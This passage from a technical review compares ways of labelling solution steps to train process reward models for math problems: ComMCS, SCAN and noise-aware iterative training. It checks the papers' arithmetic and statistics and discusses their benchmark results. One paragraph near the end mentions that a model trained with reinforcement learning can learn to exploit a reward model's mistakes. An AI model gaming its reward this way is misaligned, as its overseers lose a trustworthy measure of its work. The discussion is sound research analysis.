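According to the algorithm in the paper's 2025 version, ComMCS also tries several weights and estimates the variance of the original label as V̂ₜ(1 − V̂ₜ)/8. If all eight continuations fail, this estimate is zero, so no mixture can have a lower variance and the label remains 0. The method therefore never corrects the label of a sound step when every continuation from it fails, although a correction would help most in that case.

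The proof of unbiasedness no longer strictly applies, because the weight depends on the same eight results as the label. The bias is probably small. If the true rate is 0.2 and ComMCS uses c = 0.9 except when all eight continuations agree, the average label is 0.003 too low.

Sun, Li and colleagues measured the benefit by training PRMs from two base models on 180,000 solutions. Each PRM predicts a probability for each of nine possible success rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of an eighth, instead of a single number. The table shows how adding ComMCS changes accuracy when the PRM picks one of N solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems.

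| Base model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-math-7b-instruct | +0.4 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The 2.2-point gain quoted in the abstract is the largest of the ten. On GSM8K the gains ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points. When the PRMs guided a step-by-step search, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.4 points with the Qwen model and 0.8 with the DeepSeek model.

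Another result in the paper suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance. With c fixed at 0.99, no label can change by more than 0.01, yet the DeepSeek-based PRM's accuracy at N = 32 rose from 23.6% to 25.2%. Such a small change to the labels is unlikely to have caused a 1.6-point gain.

Sun, Li and colleagues describe their scores as averages over three random seeds and as statistically significant. But all 40 MATH-500 scores for the trained PRMs in the main comparison are exact multiples of 0.2 points, the value of one problem in 500. An average of three runs would be such a multiple only about a third of the time, so these scores may come from single runs. It is plausible that ComMCS makes soft labels more precise, but the evidence that this produces a better PRM is weak.

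Two of the baselines in these experiments used ordinary soft labels, one with squared error and one with cross-entropy. In the guided search on MATH-500, squared error scored 4.2 points lower than cross-entropy with the DeepSeek model but 0.8 points higher with the Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues started from that same Qwen model, so their choice of loss probably doesn't account for most of the 17-point gap, although the search measured answer accuracy, which is only an indirect guide to F1.

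### Predicting success and finding errors

Soft labels suit a PRM that has to predict whether a partial solution will succeed. In the coin problem, a solver could correctly decide to list every distribution by hand. If the solver is bad at long lists, that step gets a low soft label, which helps a search favor other approaches. The same label would mislead someone checking the solution for errors, because the step is sound.

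Zhang and colleagues had the opposite problem when they used their error-finding PRMs to guide a search. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed eight candidates and the PRM chose the one with the highest score. With the seven-billion-parameter PRM, the search reached 63.5% accuracy, only one percentage point more than a majority vote over eight complete solutions. They note that a correct step may still not lead to the answer, and suggest that models trained to predict success would work better for search, though they did not test one of their own.

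The evidence favours hard labels for finding errors, but only after something other than the completer has checked them. Without that check, hard and soft labels were equally poor on ProcessBench. Lowering the variance of soft labels would not fix their main fault, which is that success rates depend on the problem and the completer as well as on the step. Ding and colleagues try to allow for that dependence in SCAN, which uses soft labels only for steps near a suspected error.

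## SCAN: discounting labels by how well the completer solves the problem

SCAN, short for Self-Denoising Monte Carlo Annotation, tries to clean up rollout labels without a stronger model as judge. Ding and colleagues presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The method uses one extra number per problem, called self-confidence, which is the share of the completer's attempts at the whole problem that reach the known answer. A completer that solves a problem in 48 of 64 attempts has a self-confidence of 0.75 on it. A program calculates this number by counting correct answers, without asking the completer how confident it is.

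### How rollout errors vary with self-confidence

Ding and colleagues tested rollout labels on ProcessBench, with eight continuations per step. The labels gave the wrong position for the first error in 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer, and in 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. "No error" counts as a position, so these figures include flawed solutions that the labels marked as error-free.

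Labels that placed the error too early clustered on problems with low self-confidence, and correct labels clustered on problems with high self-confidence. When the rollouts indicated no error in a solution, that label was also more likely to be correct if self-confidence was at least 0.75. When they indicated an error on one of these easier problems, the labelled step was usually close to the true one but tended to be slightly late.

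On an easy problem, at least one continuation from a correct step almost always succeeds, so underestimation nearly disappears. But the completer can still repair a wrong step, and the first 0 then appears one or more steps later, when the mistake is harder to undo.

After SCAN's denoising, the share of wrong positions fell to 19.1% for the Llama completer and 29.4% for the Qwen completer. Before denoising, Qwen's labels had been the cleaner of the two. A likely reason for the reversal is that Qwen's overestimation errors cluster on problems it usually solves, which are the ones SCAN keeps.

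Most of the improvement probably comes from leaving out hard problems, and almost any labelling method would look more accurate on the easier part of a benchmark. SCAN also rescales the rollout scores, but a score of zero stays zero, so rescaling does not move the first step at which every continuation failed. Ding and colleagues do not report how many ProcessBench solutions remained after denoising.

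### From sampled solutions to labels

To build the training set, Ding and colleagues sampled 64 or 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They used these solutions both to estimate self-confidence on each problem and as the solutions to be labelled. SCAN keeps only problems with high self-confidence. Solutions with a correct answer go straight into the training set with every step labelled correct. For solutions with a wrong answer, SCAN samples eight continuations from each step in order, stopping at the first step from which all eight fail.

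This saves a lot of computation, because the correct solutions need no continuations. SCAN also uses every solution it runs continuations on, while Qwen's consensus filter discarded at least half.

SCAN never checks solutions with a correct answer, even though some contain flawed steps. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect these errors.

An example in their appendix shows that people can easily miss them too. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)². One step of the solution shows that c = 3 solves c³ − 4c² + 9 = 0, but according to the next step, the equation has no positive whole-number solutions. The final answer is right, and Ding and colleagues marked every step as correct. Their PRM gave the contradictory step 61.7 out of 100, its lowest score in the solution. They interpreted this as low confidence in a correct step,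 but the step is wrong, so the lower score was justified.

For solutions with a wrong answer, let c_t be the share of successful continuations after step t, S the self-confidence, and e the first step from which all continuations fail. The label is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \min(c_t/S,\ 1) & \text{if } e - t \le d \\ 1 & \text{if } e - t > d \end{cases}$$

where d, the tolerance distance, is 2. Steps close to the predicted error therefore get soft labels, and earlier steps get a hard label of 1. Suppose self-confidence is 0.75 and the fifth step is the first from which every continuation fails.

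| Step | Successful continuations | Hard label | Ordinary soft label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the error is actually in step 4, the hard label is wrong, and a PRM that correctly scores the step at 0.05 gets a cross-entropy loss of 3.0. With SCAN's label of 0.17, the loss is 0.54. The lowest possible loss for that label is 0.45, so the PRM's correct score adds little to the loss.

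If the error is in step 5, step 4 is sound and SCAN's label for it is misleading. A PRM that correctly scores step 4 at 0.95 gets a loss of 2.5 under SCAN's label, compared with 0.05 under the hard label.

SCAN thus assumes that a step with one success in eight is more likely to be wrong than right. This is reasonable on a problem with a self-confidence of 0.75, because if continuations from step 4 succeeded at that rate, eight of them would produce at most one success only about once in 2,600 cases. The same count is much weaker evidence of an error on a hard problem. This may be why Li and colleagues got worse PRMs when they labelled every step with a single success as wrong, whatever the problem's difficulty.

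Ding and colleagues trained PRMs with several tolerance distances and chose 2. At this distance, errors more than two steps before the predicted one keep a label of 1. A distance of 2 did better than both 0, which gives hard labels throughout, and the full length of the solution, which gives soft labels throughout. The comparison used the same benchmarks as the final results, so the benefit of choosing 2 may be somewhat exaggerated.

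### What dividing by self-confidence corrects

The division compares the completer's chances after step t with its chances at the start of the problem. Because the same model writes the solutions and the continuations in SCAN, Bayes' theorem gives the ratio an exact meaning:

$$\frac{c_t}{S} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t)}{P(\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t)}$$

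Here c_t is the true success rate, which eight continuations only estimate. A ratio of 0.5 means these steps are half as common among the completer's successful solutions as among all its solutions. The ratio is a closer measure of correctness than the raw success rate, but it still describes what the completer tends to do.

Whether the division is fair depends on which part of the problem is hard. Suppose the completer gets through the part up to step t with probability a, and finishes correctly from there with probability b. Its self-confidence is ab. If step t is sound, c_t is b and the ratio is 1/a, which SCAN caps at 1. If step t is wrong and the completer repairs it with probability r before finishing, c_t is rb and the label is r/a. In both cases b cancels, so the difficulty of the remaining work does not affect the label.

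The difficulty of the earlier work does not. In the invented cases below, the completer repairs a wrong step 20% of the time.

| Hard part of the problem | a | b | Self-confidence | Label of a sound step | Label of a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step t | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Before step t | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.67 |

The two problems have the same self-confidence, and the completer is equally likely to repair the error, but the wrong step's label is three times as high in the second case. The division is therefore justified when the difficulty lies ahead, but it makes the label too high when the solution has already passed the hard part.

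Selecting problems with high self-confidence limits this distortion. If self-confidence must be at least 0.75, a is at least 0.75 too, and the division can raise a label by at most a third. The labels also need less correction. If a sound step within the tolerance distance has a true success rate of 0.75, equal to the self-confidence, its label averages 0.92 with the division and 0.75 without it. The average stays below 1 because the cap lowers estimates above 1 but doesn't raise those below it.

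Difficulty can also come from the approach a solution takes, such as listing every distribution by hand in the coin problem. If the completer solves the problem 80% of the time overall but finishes the list correctly only 20% of the time, a sound step that chooses to make a list gets a label of 0.25 when it falls within the tolerance distance. Self-confidence has one value per problem, so it doesn't reflect differences between approaches.

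It also cannot correct the label of a sound step from which every continuation fails, such as step 2 in the original coin example. SCAN avoids this mistake only if self-confidence is low enough that it leaves the problem out. It therefore favours easy problems, as the Qwen filter does, but SCAN does so by design and before generating the continuations.

Ding and colleagues also intend the division to make labels from different completers comparable, since a strong completer succeeds more often than a weak one from the same step. This works for correct steps but may not work for wrong ones. Suppose a strong completer has a self-confidence of 0.95 and succeeds half the time after a wrong step, while a weaker one has a self-confidence of 0.75 and succeeds 10% of the time. After the division, their labels for the same error are 0.53 and 0.13. The division adjusts for how well each model solves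 the problem, but a strong model's advantage may be much larger in repairing errors than in solving the problem.

Xie and colleagues call SCAN the work closest to their own, but argue that it only reduces noise among the rollouts of a fixed model. SCAN's larger dataset does combine three completers, but each solution gets its labels from only one.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and discards rollout labels. For each step, its PRM estimates the probability that the solution already contains an error. Training takes a weighted average of these probabilities, which gives the highest ones the most weight, and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong. This removes the completer's influence on the labels. But where the final answer is the only label, the method assumes, as SCAN does, that a correct answer means a flawless solution.

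Ding and colleagues found that sampling 128 solutions per problem gave better PRMs than sampling 64, with 30,000 training examples in each case. They attribute the improvement to a more accurate estimate of self-confidence. In the worked example, the uncertainty in self-confidence shifts step 3's label of 0.5 by about 0.04 with 64 samples and 0.03 with 128, while the uncertainty from having only eight continuations shifts it by about 0.23. Dividing by a more precise estimate can therefore explain little of the improvement. Better selection of problems might explain more, or the larger sample may have changed the training data in some other way.

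### Results against human labels

Ding and colleagues built two datasets. SCAN-Base has 101,000 examples, all written and labelled by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. SCAN-Pro adds 26,000 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 71,000 from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for a total of 197,000. The PRMs start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and are trained for only one pass over the data, because further passes led to rapid overfitting.

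The PRM trained on SCAN-Base averaged an F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on SCAN-Pro averaged 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K.

| | F1, PRM800K | F1, SCAN-Pro | Errors found, PRM800K | Errors found, SCAN-Pro | Flawless passed, PRM800K | Flawless passed, SCAN-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.2 | 80.9 | 53.1% | 72.9% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| MATH | 62.6 | 65.3 | 48.0% | 58.6% | 90.1% | 73.6% |
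| OlympiadBench | 50.7 | 45.9 | 35.7% | 44.2% | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 44.3 | 44.2 | 29.8% | 37.8% | 86.3% | 53.1% |

SCAN-Pro's lead depends on GSM8K, the easiest source. Without it, the PRM trained on human labels averages 52.5, SCAN-Pro 51.8 and SCAN-Base 51.1. Coming that close to human labels with small completers and no judge is still a good result, but it doesn't show that the SCAN labels are better.

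The SCAN-Pro model finds more errors on every source than the PRM trained on human labels, but it also rejects far more flawless solutions. On OlympiadBench it accepts only 47.8% of them. If these solutions had ten steps each and false alarms were independent, SCAN-Pro would wrongly flag about 7% of correct steps, compared with 1.4% for the human-label PRM. The human-label PRM has the higher average over all eight accuracies, 65.7% to 59.8%. This lead does not show in F1 because SCAN-Pro's two accuracies are closer together.

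The rejections more likely arise because rollout labels still train the PRM to predict success, which is rarer on olympiad problems. Training only on MATH problems can't explain them, since PRM800K also covers only MATH. The Qwen team's PRM, trained on 860,000 solutions with raw rollout labels, accepted 41.3% of the same flawless solutions, so SCAN improved on it only a little. SCAN's selection may make the problem worse, because all its flawless examples come from problems that small models usually solve. A different threshold would reduce the rejections, but the PRM would then find fewer errors.

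Ding and colleagues also checked what kinds of errors the PRM catches. It detected 15 of 20 calculation errors, 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. The samples are small, but it is plausible that the PRM is better at catching calculation errors.

False alarms matter less in Best-of-8, where a PRM only has to rank solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generating the solutions, the PRMs chose a correct answer at the following rates, averaged over four problem sets.

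| Method of choosing | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.7% |
| PRM trained on SCAN-Base | 69.1% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 69.3% |
| PRM trained on SCAN-Pro | 70.1% |
| Released Qwen PRM, 7B | 70.1% |

These results come from ranking solutions by their lowest step score. When Ding and colleagues used the last step's score instead, SCAN-Pro fell to 68.9%, almost level with the majority vote. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the solving model, SCAN-Pro reached 57.2%, ahead of the PRM trained on human labels (56.3%) and the released Qwen PRM (55.4%). But EurusPRM-Stage2 scored slightly higher, at 57.4%, despite a ProcessBench F1 of only 31.3. The Best-of-8 results are therefore weak evidence of whether SCAN's step labels are accurate.

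### The gain from 19.9 to 59.1

The abstract reports an improvement of 39.2 points on ProcessBench, from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 is the base model's score as a prompted judge, before any PRM training, so the improvement does not measure recovery from label noise.

This model is an especially poor judge. Prompted in this way, it found only 7.7% of the errors in flawed OlympiadBench solutions, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, scored 36.8 overall. Training on step labels teaches a model the basic task, even when many of the labels are wrong. The noisy baselines described earlier for the same base model scored up to about 40, so noisy labels alone can account for around half of the 39 points.

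Ding and colleagues also describe the gain as self-improvement by the seven-billion-parameter model, but that model wrote and labelled only about 13% of the SCAN-Pro data. The other two completers, both smaller, produced the rest, so the PRM learned without a stronger teacher, but mostly from their solutions rather than its own.

In an ablation against a noisy baseline, Ding and colleagues found that the tolerance distance and the division each improved both ProcessBench and Best-of-8 results. They give the scores only in a chart. The baseline uses the SCAN-Pro dataset, so the ablation seems to measure the label changes without the effect of selecting problems.

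In the only matched comparison with printed scores, Ding and colleagues combined rollout labels with a consensus filter that used QwQ-32B as a judge, and trained each PRM on 100,000 examples. Replacing standard rollout labels with SCAN's raised the PRM's score from 52.5 to 60.8 on ProcessBench and from 69.0% to 70.3% on Best-of-8. The 8.3-point gain on ProcessBench is good evidence that SCAN helps even after a strong judge has checked the labels.

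It also allows a rough estimate of SCAN's effect without a judge. Standard rollout labels would probably score below 52.5 without the filter, so SCAN-Base's 56.8 suggests a recovery of at least four points. Measured against the noisy baseline of 30.4 from Xie and colleagues, the recovery would be about 26 points. The data differ, and the range is too wide to say how SCAN compares with other repairs.

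The same experiment is less favourable to rollouts in general, since Duan and colleagues' PRM scored about 67 when trained only on QwQ-32B's labels for 100,000 different solutions. If the two sets of solutions are at all comparable, a developer who already has QwQ-32B as a judge gains nothing by requiring agreement with rollouts, even denoised ones.

### Cost, and the case for avoiding a judge

Ding and colleagues also say in the abstract that SCAN needs only 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling, but they don't show how they calculated this figure. They report that SCAN-Base took 174 GPU-hours and the full SCAN-Pro set took 375, which is about 47 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

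Some of the saving must come from the small completer, which any method could use. A model with 1.5 billion parameters uses roughly a fifth as much computation per token as one with 7 billion. Skipping the correct solutions and stopping at the first predicted error also reduce the computation.

Measuring self-confidence takes additional computation. The settings for SCAN-Base add up to 384 sampled solutions per problem, or about 2.9 million in total if every setting covered all 7,500 problems. If half of the 101,000 final examples had wrong answers and needed continuations from six steps each, labelling them would take about 2.4 million continuations, most of them shorter than a full solution. On these assumptions, sampling the solutions took more computation than labelling them. A developer who already has many solutions to each problem, for example from reinforcement learning, would avoid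 most of the sampling.

The main reason to avoid a judge in 2025, that only large models seemed to judge well, has weakened. In the SCAN paper, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model about the size of the PRM, scored 53.4 when prompted as a judge. By 2026, Sun and colleagues had measured 75.7 for Qwen3-8B, well above SCAN-Pro's 59.1. Finished PRMs are still much faster than reasoning judges. On the same four GPUs, the SCAN models graded 44 solutions per second and the DeepSeek model 0.5. But a PRM of the same design trained on a small judge's labels would run as fast as the SCAN models.

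## Noise-aware iterative training: correcting labels before and during training

SCAN, by Ding and colleagues, softens labels near a suspected error but never changes a label of 0. A method published by Xie and colleagues in January 2026 can change labels in both directions. Before training, in a stage called reflection-aware label correction, a small language model checks for continuations that succeeded only because they repaired the step in question. During the second stage, noise-aware iterative training, the PRM's own scores replace the labels they contradict. Unlike Qwen's consensus filter, neither stage discards whole solutions.

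### Cancelling votes that depend on a repair

Under the usual rule for hard labels, each successful continuation is in effect a vote for the step, and one vote is enough. Xie and colleagues have a judge read each successful continuation together with the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question. The prompt tells the judge to mark the step incorrect if the continuation fixes a flaw that the step introduced, and to ignore unrelated corrections. If the judge marks the step incorrect, that continuation loses its vote:

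$$y = \max_k\, \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)\,(1 - f_k)$$

Here f_k is 1 if the judge finds that continuation k repaired the step, and 0 otherwise.

In the coin problem, step 3 claims that C(7,2) is 42, and four continuations reach the right answer by recalculating it. The label changes from 1 to 0 only if the judge spots all four repairs. A judge that spots each repair 80% of the time, independently, will spot all four only 41% of the time. Conversely, a sound step with only one successful continuation is wrongly labelled 0 if the judge mistakes that continuation for a repair.

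Step 1 keeps its label of 1, since three continuations build on it without repairing anything. Step 2 is sound, but all eight continuations from it failed, so the judge has no successful continuation to check and the label stays 0. The first stage can therefore reduce overestimation but not underestimation.

A small judge can manage this task because the continuation contains the correction. Finding an error unaided is harder, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge used here, scored only 36.8 on ProcessBench when prompted to do so. Xie and colleagues found that this judge matched or slightly beat a 14-billion-parameter one in most settings.

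However, the judge has to read many continuations. The 128,000 training solutions contain about a million steps, which have about eight million continuations. If half of those succeeded, the judge would read four million, compared with 128,000 readings if it judged each solution once. Training another PRM on the same judge's direct verdicts would show whether the extra reading is worthwhile.

### How accurate the corrected labels are

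Xie and colleagues checked the labels against the human labels in PRM800K. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completer and judge, the first stage raised F1 from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 0.610 to 0.682. This F1 is calculated over individual steps, so it is not comparable with ProcessBench F1.

Together, the two measures show which labels changed. If A is the accuracy, the share of all steps that belong to the class F1 measures and have the right label is

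$$h = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

This share rose from 21% to 35%. Cancelling votes can only turn a 1 into a 0, so the measured class must be the wrong steps. The share of steps that are correct and labelled correct then fell from 40% to 34%. By these figures, the judge corrected the labels of about 13% of steps and wrongly changed those of about 6%, so nearly a third of its changes were mistakes. Xie and colleagues describe the improvement as higher precision with similar recall, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

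The corrected labels still disagree with the human ones on 32% of steps. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.710 for the same completer, presumably with the larger judge, which leaves 29% of labels wrong. The training set may be somewhat cleaner or noisier, because a different completer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, generated its continuations.

### Replacing labels with the PRM's scores

The second stage starts with one pass of training on the corrected hard labels. The PRM then scores every step in the training set. The score replaces the label wherever the two differ by more than 0.3, and the PRM trains for another pass. Two more rounds follow, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1.

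The table continues the coin problem with invented scores. It assumes that each round starts from the labels that the previous round left.

| Step | In truth | Label after the judge | Score | Label, threshold 0.3 | Score | Label, threshold 0.2 | Score | Label, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
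| 3 | wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | follows from the error | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

Step 2's label rises from 0 to 0.78 because the PRM has learned from other solutions that steps of this kind are usually sound. If the PRM had scored the step at 0.20 throughout, the label would have stayed at 0 for two rounds and ended at 0.20. The second stage can correct a label that is too low only if the PRM already scores the step well above it.

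### Results on 128,000 solutions

Xie and colleagues trained PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same solutions with three versions of the labels.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the first stage | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After both stages | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The two stages contributed about equally to the 27-point recovery on ProcessBench. During the second stage, F1 rose from 64.3 to 77.9 on GSM8K and from 48.5 to 64.6 on MATH. Together with the overall averages, these figures imply an average gain of about 11 points on the two olympiad sources, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The paper's text gives a final Omni-MATH score of 57.4, identical to the overall average. This is probably a misprint, because it would leave OlympiadBench below 30.

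The average score of a smaller PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 26.0 to 32.4 and then 39.0. These averages don't match the accuracies printed beside them. After the first stage, for example, this PRM found 39.5% of the errors on GSM8K and passed 76.2% of the flawless solutions. The harmonic mean of these two accuracies is 52.0, but the paper reports 43.5. Recalculating every entry gives averages of 26.5, 36.8 and 40.8, which reduces the second stage's gain from 6.6 points to 4.0. On OlympiadBench, both accuracies fell slightly during the second stage.

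In two examples from the paper, most of the change in score came from the first stage. One solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. The PRM trained on rollout labels scored this step 40 out of 100, compared with 91 after the first stage and 89 after both. Xie and colleagues credit iterative training with overriding the misleading label, but the PRM already scored the step highly before that training began. Another solution wrongly treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The score for that step fell from 89 to 43 after the first stage and was 36 after both.

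On Best-of-8, both stages improved results for every solving model, but the finished PRM did not always beat simpler methods. The single answer in the table comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token.

| Solving model | Single answer | Majority vote | PRM, rollout labels | PRM, first stage | PRM, both stages | Released Qwen PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
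| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 66.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.8% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.9% | 75.1% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

With the largest solving model, a single answer was more accurate than the PRM's choice from eight. The finished PRM also came within 0.3 points of the released Qwen PRM in all three rows, despite scoring 16 points lower on ProcessBench. Xie and colleagues list MATH-500, which is normally a test set, among the sources of their training problems. If its problems were in the training data, the Best-of-8 results on MATH could be too high.

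Xie and colleagues attribute most of the remaining ProcessBench gap to the amount of data. When they increased the training set from 16,000 to 128,000 solutions, F1 on MATH rose from 44.6 to 64.6. The Qwen PRM was trained on 1.5 million solutions, but nobody has shown that the improvement continues that far.

They also note that their PRMs have at most seven billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones, and that they did not test the PRMs in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a harsher test than ranking eight finished solutions, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found that a PRM trained on human labels was prone to such exploitation, while one trained on a language model's own evaluations was less so. ProcessBench scores may therefore poorly predict how well a PRM works as a reward.

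### Why a replaced label has no immediate effect

Xie and colleagues designed the second stage for data with little remaining noise, but about 30% of the corrected labels may still be wrong. Whether the stage can correct that many errors depends on how replaced labels affect training.

With cross-entropy loss, which Li and colleagues use in their model of label noise, the derivative of the loss with respect to the PRM's logit (its output before conversion to a probability) is the PRM's score minus the label. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) derives this for neural networks in general.

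In the coin problem, the PRM first scores step 2 at 0.65 while its label is 0. The derivative is 0.65, so training lowers the score. When 0.65 replaces the label, the derivative becomes zero, so at that moment the step has no effect on training, and the new label doesn't push the score towards 1.

This changes once training on other examples moves the score. At 0.72, the derivative is 0.07, and the label of 0.65 pulls the score back down. A replaced label therefore weakly holds the PRM to its earlier score until a later round updates the label. All of this assumes that each stage continues from the PRM that supplied the scores. If a stage restarted from the base model, the replaced labels would train it like any other soft labels.

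The thresholds also limit how strongly any label can affect the PRM. At the start of the last round, no label differs from the PRM's score by more than 0.1, so no derivative exceeds 0.1. This protects the PRM from wrong labels that its scores contradict, but it also removes useful corrections. If the PRM scores a wrong step at 0.8 and the label is correctly 0, the rule replaces the label with 0.8, and the PRM learns nothing from its mistake. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that train only on examples the model rates as plausible, because such examples tend to be easy and so produce small gradients and slow learning.

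An older experiment suggests that ignoring doubtful labels can be nearly as good as replacing them. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), Reed, Lee and colleagues trained a network to detect people in photographs where many people had no label. Ordinary training reached an average precision of 30.9%. An earlier method, which dropped the four most confident detections in each image from the loss, reached 44.1%. Reed and colleagues pointed out that dropping these detections is equivalent to using the network's predictions as their labels. Their own method, which mixed the given labels with the network's yes-or-no predictions, reached 44.6%.

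### How ignoring some labels can correct others

A step's score can still be corrected when its own label contributes zero gradient. If the rule removes the gradient from wrong labels on one kind of step, those labels no longer offset the right labels on similar steps, which can then move the score.

Suppose a share q of the labels on some kind of step are 1 and the rest are 0, and the PRM has learned to score these steps at q. If q is above 0.7, the first round keeps every 1 and replaces every 0 with q. The average label becomes

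$$q + (1-q)\,q = 1 - (1-q)^2$$

With q = 0.75, the average rises to 0.94. The table shows the score for all three rounds, assuming the PRM fully learns the average label in each one.

| Share of labels that are 1 | Score before | After threshold 0.3 | After threshold 0.2 | After threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

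If the steps are sound, the first row is a successful correction and the last row is a failure. The completer usually fails on the steps in the last row, and the procedure moves the PRM's score further toward "incorrect". In the middle row, every label differs from the score by more than 0.3, so the rule replaces them all with 0.60 and the score stops changing. The procedure therefore strengthens a large majority among the labels, whether or not that majority is right.

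The error rate measured on PRM800K is just inside the range where the PRM should not improve. If 32% of labels were wrong on every kind of step, the PRM would score correct steps at 0.68 and incorrect ones at 0.32. Every label would then differ from its score by at least 0.32, and the first round would replace them all. The real PRM did improve, so either the errors are unevenly spread across kinds of step or its scores are more extreme than its labels justify.

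The errors are probably uneven, since Ding and colleagues found that underestimation was concentrated on problems the completer rarely solves. The second stage should then help most on easier problems and may confirm mistakes on hard ones. The small PRM became slightly less accurate on OlympiadBench, which fits this expectation, but the larger PRM gained about 11 points across the two olympiad sources.

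### Self-confirmation

Training a model on its own predictions is an old idea, usually called self-training or bootstrapping, and so is the worry that the model will confirm its own mistakes. Reed and colleagues warned that too much distrust of the labels "carries the risk of ending up with a delusional agent". In their method, the training target for an example with label t and prediction p is

$$\beta t + (1-\beta)\,p$$

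where β sets how much the given label counts. In an experiment with handwritten digits and deliberately corrupted labels, the best β was 0.95, so the label kept nearly all its influence. The method of Xie and colleagues uses β = 1 for labels within the threshold and β = 0 for the rest.

Reed and colleagues also tried rounding the prediction to the most likely class before mixing it in, which worked better. On the digits, the unrounded version did only slightly better than ordinary training. On photographs of facial expressions, accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with unrounded predictions and 86.8% with rounded ones. Rounding gives the model something to learn, since a score of 0.65 becomes a target of 1, but it also does more damage when the prediction is wrong.

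Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, prove that retraining a model on its own rounded predictions can improve its accuracy. Their proof covers a simple linear classifier trained on labels that flip at random, independently of the example, and it requires a suitable amount of data. The benefit grows as the two classes get further apart. In one simulation with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. Retraining brought no improvement when the classes were poorly separated.

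Das and colleagues got their best practical results by retraining only on examples where the prediction matched the given label. This raised accuracy by 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The last round of Xie and colleagues' method is similar, because a label keeps its original value only if the PRM's prediction is close to it. This round is in effect a consensus filter on single steps, with the PRM as the second labeller.

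But that second labeller learned from the first, so its mistakes are not independent. Das and colleagues added random noise to protect the privacy of the people behind the labels, and a model can average such noise out. Rollout errors are harder to average out because they recur on the same kinds of steps. If a completer always miscounts long lists, the PRM learns that sound steps leading to long lists are wrong, so its agreement with the next such label is not evidence that the label is correct.

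Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this kind of damage in image classification. They call it confirmation bias, meaning that a network overfits to its own wrong predictions. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, plain self-training had an error rate of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes the network less confident, reduced this to 7.2%. With 500 labelled images, the error rate was still 32.1% with blending, and including a minimum number of labelled images in every batch helped. The equivalent for a PRM would be to add some human-labelled steps to each batch, which Xie and colleagues did not do.

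Self-training for PRMs can also fail completely. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses a language model's probabilities to score possible error positions in several solutions at once. The score became misleadingly high when every solution had the same label, because the language model treated the earlier solutions as examples to follow. The researchers had to correct the score and also added a term that keeps the PRM from becoming certain too early.

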